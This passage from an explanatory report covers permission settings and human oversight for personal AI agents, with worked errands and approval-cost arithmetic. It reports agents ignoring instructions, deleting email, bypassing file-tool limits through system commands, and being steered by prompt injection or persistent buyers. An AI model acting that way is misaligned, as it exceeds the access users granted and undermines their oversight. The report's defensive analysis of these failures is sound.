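Her instruction was only more text in the model's input, and nothing outside the model prevented a deletion. An enforced limit is different because software outside the model carries out the action and can block it. If the email provider had given the agent permission to read but not delete, or if a separate program had held each deletion until she clicked a button, the agent could not have deleted anything on its own, even if it ignored her instruction.

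*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of programming agents that misused files or exposed them to misuse. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its working text, and one agent wrote that it tended to "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28, the instruction was no longer in that text, because programs shorten it in long sessions. A more obedient model would help with the first problem but not the second. The reports can't show how often agents disobey, since people mostly write about failures.

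Enforced limits can fail too, usually because they cover only one route. In 77 of the reports, an agent could get around a limit on its file tools by running an ordinary system command. Similarly, a personal agent whose email connection forbids deletion could still delete messages through a browser logged in to the same mailbox. The limit does little good unless the user blocks both routes.

Telling an agent to stop only gives it another instruction, which it may not follow. Disconnecting the account takes away the agent's access, although it can't bring back what the agent has already deleted.

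Written instructions are still useful for telling an agent what the user wants. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises users to give a dot rules before they rely on it, and contrasts letting it find a better internet deal with letting it sign up to a new provider. An instruction works well for finding the deal, but for signing up, the user also needs a setting that makes the dot ask before it commits to anything.

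### Do agents push people out of oversight?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better approval prompts won't be enough, because using agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. When a machine handles the routine work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens.

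Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. Companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries and the company counts each approval as a success, training could favour prompts that people approve without thinking.

Much of their evidence concerns programmers and other professionals, and it applies only partly to personal errands. Noticing that a dental appointment is on the wrong day doesn't take years of practice, but it does require people to know their own plans. Someone who hasn't looked at their calendar for three months, because the agent manages it, may approve the cancellation of a cardiology appointment without remembering what it was for. Many of the suggested remedies are also meant for workplaces, such as rotating supervisors or scheduling shifts, which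 a household can't do.

The reply is that people supervise badly because they get too many prompts with too little information. Good evidence supports part of this. Zhou and colleagues saved time by placing checks well, and volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved fewer than half as many harmful requests when the prompt gave complete information. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. A user can review an email draft in the same way before it is sent, but can't hold back a phone call or payment that the agent has already made.

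Yan's results suggest that showing fewer prompts is not enough by itself. The automatic reviewer cut the prompts from 18 to 10 and kept every one for an action that went beyond the user's request, but people didn't refuse more of these actions than the group that saw all 18 prompts. The prompts looked the same in both groups and didn't tell users when an action went beyond their request. Adding that warning might have helped, but the study didn't test it.

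Mitchell and colleagues accept that some design changes would help, such as limiting what an agent may do without approval, reviewing related actions together, and adding deliberate friction before important decisions, for example by having users record their own choice before they see the agent's. For a hotel booking, the user could enter the dates again instead of pressing "approve", which would catch a wrong weekend even if they had stopped reading the prompts. Such a step would be tiresome for groceries but reasonable for a $400 room the user can't cancel. The researchers also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so a company that adds such a step may lose customers to one that doesn't.

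## Setting permissions task by task

Asking the user to retype the dates as a check makes sense for a hotel booking but not for a grocery order, so one permission setting can't suit everything an agent does. Most published views on autonomy are about agents in general and need some adapting before they apply to a task like booking a haircut.

### Published views on autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, measures an agent's autonomy by how far its developers designed it to work without the user. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

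| The user's role | Who does what | In a dental booking |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The user picks a clinic and asks the agent for its opening hours |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The agent looks for clinics while the user fills in a form |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and feedback | The agent asks whether an early slot matters more than a nearby clinic |
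| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or a step needs the user's consent | The agent picks Tuesday at 8:30 and asks for a yes or no |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The user finds the appointment in the calendar |

The essay's main claim is that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every action, and a less capable one can work alone on a simple, well-defined job. So a better model should probably make fewer mistakes, but that alone doesn't determine whether to remove the approval step.

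The essay recommends the approver level for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, and suggests that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Its main example is a long research project, where an early error can spoil all the work that follows. The warning applies less strongly to small errands, because a mistake such as booking a haircut for the wrong hour does much less damage.

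Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a firmer position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that risks grow as people give up control. They find no clear benefit from fully autonomous systems, which they define as those that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They think semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

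Some of their evidence comes from situations with much higher stakes. They recount that in 1980 computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a good argument for an independent check before a catastrophe, but it is little help in deciding who should approve a haircut booking. Their warning that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it is more relevant to ordinary errands.

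The two works use "full autonomy" differently. An agent that can only book and cancel at one salon, and never consults its user, is at the top level of the essay's scale. Mitchell and colleagues would not call it fully autonomous, because its developer fixed what it can do. Muse is harder to classify. Sheasha writes that it "builds its own tools, and edits itself", which sounds like Mitchell and colleagues' definition, but its contact with the outside world goes through Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Whether Muse is the kind of agent they oppose therefore depends on how well Sentinel works.

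The companies argue for always-on agents largely by pointing to jobs that the user would never have requested. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, relays OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. An agent that waits for instructions can't help with something its user has forgotten. Meta also cites slow jobs that the agent has to keep returning to, such as getting a better price for a car.

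These positions are close together on the riskiest steps. None of them defends an agent that buys a non-refundable flight without asking, or objects to one that looks up opening hours. In its January 2025 safety report on Operator, an earlier agent that used a browser, OpenAI warned about mistakes that are hard to reverse and promised confirmation prompts before critical actions. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

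The disagreement is about the cases in between, such as routine messages and small repeat purchases, and about how much an agent should read when it has no assigned task. An agent can notice a forgotten invoice only if it can read widely. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that each source an agent connects to adds risk, because a breach then exposes more.

Another objection is that an agent may take over tasks people would want to do themselves, even if it makes no errors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described an agent that plans recipes for weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Fortune (2026) quotes Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, asking what the agent does that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to. Permission settings can't resolve this objection, though a parent might let the agent order the flour and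 still choose the recipe with the child.

### A procedure for one errand

To decide how much freedom an errand warrants, a user or designer can work through it in five steps:

1. List every action in the errand, including easily forgotten ones such as writing the calendar entry.
2. Mark the first action that the user can't undo cheaply.
3. Estimate the harm if that action is wrong and nobody corrects it, then do the same for any later action that is hard to undo.
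4. List the data that each action needs and who will receive it.
5. For each action, choose whether the agent should act, act and report, ask, or leave the step to the user.

The first hard-to-undo action matters most because, if the agent asks for approval just before it, the user can catch mistakes from all the earlier steps while they are still easy to fix. That action may be a disclosure rather than a payment. For example, the agent might email a clinic the user's name and date of birth to ask about openings, well before it reaches the "confirm" button.

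A rough estimate of the harm is enough to decide whether the agent should ask first. Suppose the agent gets 2% of such actions wrong, the user would catch half of those errors when prompted, and reading the prompt takes 17 cents' worth of the user's time, as in the earlier examples. Asking is then worthwhile if an irreversible error would cost more than about $17.

*Act* suits looking things up. *Act and report* suits changes the user can still reverse after reading the report, so it fails if the report arrives overnight and the deadline for undoing the change passes before the user wakes up. *Ask* suits steps where a mistake would do more harm and the user could spot it in the approval request.

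*Leave to the user* is for steps where an approval prompt wouldn't give enough protection, either because the user may be unable to judge the step from the prompt or because the step may need a secret that the agent doesn't otherwise require. For instance, if the agent needs the user's approval to use an insurance number, it still has the number.

These settings resemble the defaults that Waghmare and Sufi assign to their reversibility classes, but here the harm estimate can override the class, so a harmless disclosure needs no prompt.

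The answers also depend on the product. Meta says that when Muse pays through Link, eligible purchases come with no-fee returns and a return guarantee. That could move buying a kettle from "ask" to "act and report", though a return guarantee for goods won't help with a flight booking.

### Six errands

The table assumes a healthy adult with no unusual safety concerns.

| Errand | First step that is hard to undo | Likely harm if wrong | Data the agent needs | Setting |
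|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant table | Confirming, if there is a deposit or the cancellation deadline is near | About $25 | Free evenings, name, phone number, party size | Act and report if cancelling stays free for another day, otherwise ask |
| Haircut | None until the salon's cancellation deadline | A small fee or a wasted trip | Busy times, name, phone number, usual salon | Act and report |
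| Dentist appointment | Sending personal details to the clinic | A $50 fee, a long wait or a leaked insurance number | Busy times, plan name, then name and phone number | Search alone, ask before booking, leave the insurance number to the user |
| Grocery reorder | Payment, or the moment the shop starts packing | Some unwanted food, or the whole spending cap after a hijack | The usual list, the address, a capped payment token | Act and report for the usual items, ask about new ones |
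| Non-refundable flight | Payment | The whole fare | Dates, airports, the passenger's exact name | Search alone, then leave the dates and payment to the user |
| Selling to a stranger | Accepting a price or sending an address | A poor deal, or a stranger at the door | A description and the asking price | Answer questions alone, ask before accepting an offer, leave the address and meeting time to the user |

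Some users need stricter settings than these. A grocer's substitution is a nuisance for most households but could be dangerous for someone with a nut allergy, who should have the agent refuse substitutions or ask about each one. Diners who rely on Resy should make Resy bookings themselves, because they could lose their account for using an agent.

Booking the flight stays with the user even if the airline gives a full refund for 24 hours. The expected loss on a $400 fare is then about 80 cents, the same as for the earlier hotel room with free cancellation. A check that catches half the errors saves up to 40 cents, so it is still worth the few seconds the user spends typing the dates.

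In the sale, the agent doesn't receive the seller's lowest acceptable price, because a persistent buyer might get the agent to reveal it. With these settings, Matt Robb would have had to approve the offer for his keyboard and send the address himself, so Usman's family could not have arrived without Robb knowing.

### The dentist appointment in full

A one-line setting such as "ask before booking" leaves most of the dental errand unspecified. This is a fuller set of permissions:

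| Part of the errand | What the agent may do | What it may see or send | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar | Check mornings in the next 14 days | Busy times only, without titles, places or guests | Calendar sharing hides the details, but the date range is only an instruction |
| Finding a clinic | Search directories and clinic websites | The plan name and a rough location | A browser with no saved logins |
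| Asking clinics | Write to four at most, with up to six messages each | The plan name, "check-up" and possible mornings | A separate email address, but the numbers are only instructions |
| Holding a slot | Hold one at a time | No personal details | An instruction |
| Booking | Ask once, then submit the approved booking | Name, phone number and the separate email address | An approval prompt |
| Insurance number, date of birth, medicines and allergies | Send the user a link to the form | None of these details | The agent never receives them |
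| No-show fee | State the amount and the deadline | No card number | The user enters a virtual card capped at $50 |
| Calendar entry | Add the appointment and the cancellation deadline | The time and the clinic | The agent writes to its own calendar, which the user can view |
| Changing or cancelling | Ask every time | The booking reference | An approval prompt |
| Anything else | Nothing | No main inbox, contacts or patient portal | The user doesn't connect them |

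All access ends when the clinic confirms the appointment, or after 14 days if it doesn't. The user then stops sharing the calendar, unless the permission expires automatically.

If the booking, insurance details and card details are all on one form, the agent should stop before submitting it so the user can check the slot and finish the form at the same time. The errand then takes the user perhaps three minutes.

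Several of the limits are only instructions, which the agent might ignore. This is tolerable for the limit on clinics, because if the agent writes to six instead of four, two more receptionists learn that somebody with a common insurance plan wants a check-up. The insurance number, the card and the calendar titles need stronger protection, so their limits work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

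Existing products support some of this. According to Axios, Meta says users can restrict Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Muse also keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do, which the user can compare with the list above.

### What a record of success is worth

If an agent has handled an errand correctly many times, the user may reasonably want to stop approving each one. The length of the record determines how much it shows. Suppose the agent makes an error on a fraction *p* of bookings, and the errors are independent. The chance of *n* bookings in a row with no error is

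*(1 − p)ⁿ*.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is about −3. For small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is close to −*p*, which gives the 3/*n* rule used earlier:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*.

Sixty bookings without an error therefore rule out, at this level of confidence, only error rates above 5%. An agent that gets one booking in 50 wrong would still complete 60 without an error about 30% of the time. After a single error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the user needs about 95 bookings in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 5%.

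The user can then compare the bound on the error rate with the cost of asking. If a prompt costs 17 cents and catches half the errors, it stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 34 cents divided by the harm from an error. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes nearly nine error-free errands for every dollar of harm, or 88 for a grocery order whose mistakes cost $10.

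For cheap errands, this standard is stricter than necessary. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, the expected error rate after *n* errands without an error is 1/(*n* + 2) (Laplace's rule of succession). After 28 grocery orders without an error, the estimate is 1/30, which is low enough. A user could approve each weekly order for about six months and then let the agent act and report.

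Users learn how reliable an agent is soonest on errands they delegate often. At one haircut every six weeks, 60 haircuts take nearly seven years, and few people book enough non-refundable flights to learn much from them. A user's count of the agent's errors should include those corrected at the approval prompt, such as a wrong date, even if the final booking was right.

A record applies only to the conditions that produced it:

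- *A new task.* Booking 60 restaurant tables correctly doesn't show that the agent can tell one dental network from another.
- *A model update.* A new model may make different mistakes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, although the review could be quicker for a minor update. Users have no such certificate and may not hear about an update at all, so providers should announce updates and restore the prompts for costly actions.
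- *An attack.* The 3/*n* rule treats errors as random, but an attacker chooses when to strike and what to write. If none of the 60 bookings involved hostile text, they provide no evidence about how the agent would respond to it.

Because an agent can be attacked, a good record can justify fewer prompts but not wider access. After a long run of correct grocery orders, an agent can stop asking about milk, but it should keep the $150 spending cap.

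The essay also proposes measuring how much help an agent needs. Testers would first let it work alone, then add approvals and closer human involvement until it reached a chosen success rate. This would be useful for comparing products, but a single pass mark doesn't reflect how much harm a failure causes. A 95% success rate may be fine for booking restaurant tables but would be terrible for booking non-refundable flights. It is safer for a household to start with approvals and remove them as the agent builds a good record.

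### Does this give up too much convenience?

An agent that keeps stopping to ask saves its user less time. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt under the session-aware gate. Requiring prompts only for high-severity actions would have left 312 uninterrupted and cut prompts across all ordinary runs by 43%, but it would have missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions that the gate caught.

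The procedure can ignore small harms, which the gate could not. Of the six errands in the table, the haircut, the usual groceries and most restaurant bookings need no prompt once the agent has a reasonable track record. An always-on agent also keeps much of its value, because it can look for forgotten invoices and price cuts with read-only access. In both of OpenAI's examples, the dot waited for approval before it acted. Broad read access still exposes private information, and the user has to weigh that separately.

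An agent that has to wait for approval can miss a booking when minutes matter. If a cardiology slot opens at 3 a.m., it may be gone by the time the user wakes up. To avoid this delay, the user can approve one narrow action in advance, such as booking any slot with a named cardiologist before May 10 that can be cancelled for free.

The objection is strongest for one-off errands. Setting up the dental permissions might take ten minutes, while phoning a familiar clinic takes five. Few people will write a table like the one above for a check-up they book twice a year. Users can reuse the calendar arrangement and the separate email address for later errands, but most will need their agent's maker to supply sensible permission sets they can adjust.

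### When harmless steps combine

Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. The procedure can miss these combinations because it examines actions one at a time. Suppose a seller gives a buyer a home address on Monday and arranges a pickup for the following week. On Wednesday the buyer asks to come earlier, and the seller's agent replies that the seller is away until Sunday. The answer is honest and seems harmless on its own, but the buyer now knows where the seller lives and that the home may be empty.

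Waghmare and Sufi's gate addresses part of the problem, since it would require approval for the reply about Sunday once the agent had read the seller's data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a design rule inspired partly by Willison's "lethal trifecta", is meant to limit the harm prompt injection can do. Both mainly target attacks and leaks, and neither would stop an agent from holding tables at five restaurants or splitting one large purchase into several small ones. Preventing that requires limits on totals, such as a weekly spending cap or a maximum number of open reservations.

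As a final check, the user can also read the whole list of actions together and ask what each person or company will know by the end, and what the agent will have spent or promised in total. This would catch the address and the absence if both were part of the same sale. It would probably miss them if the agent mentioned the trip while arranging something else with the same person, because the two errands would have separate lists. Keeping each errand in its own session, without shared memory, makes such combinations less likely, but the agent then can't use what it learned in one errand in the next.
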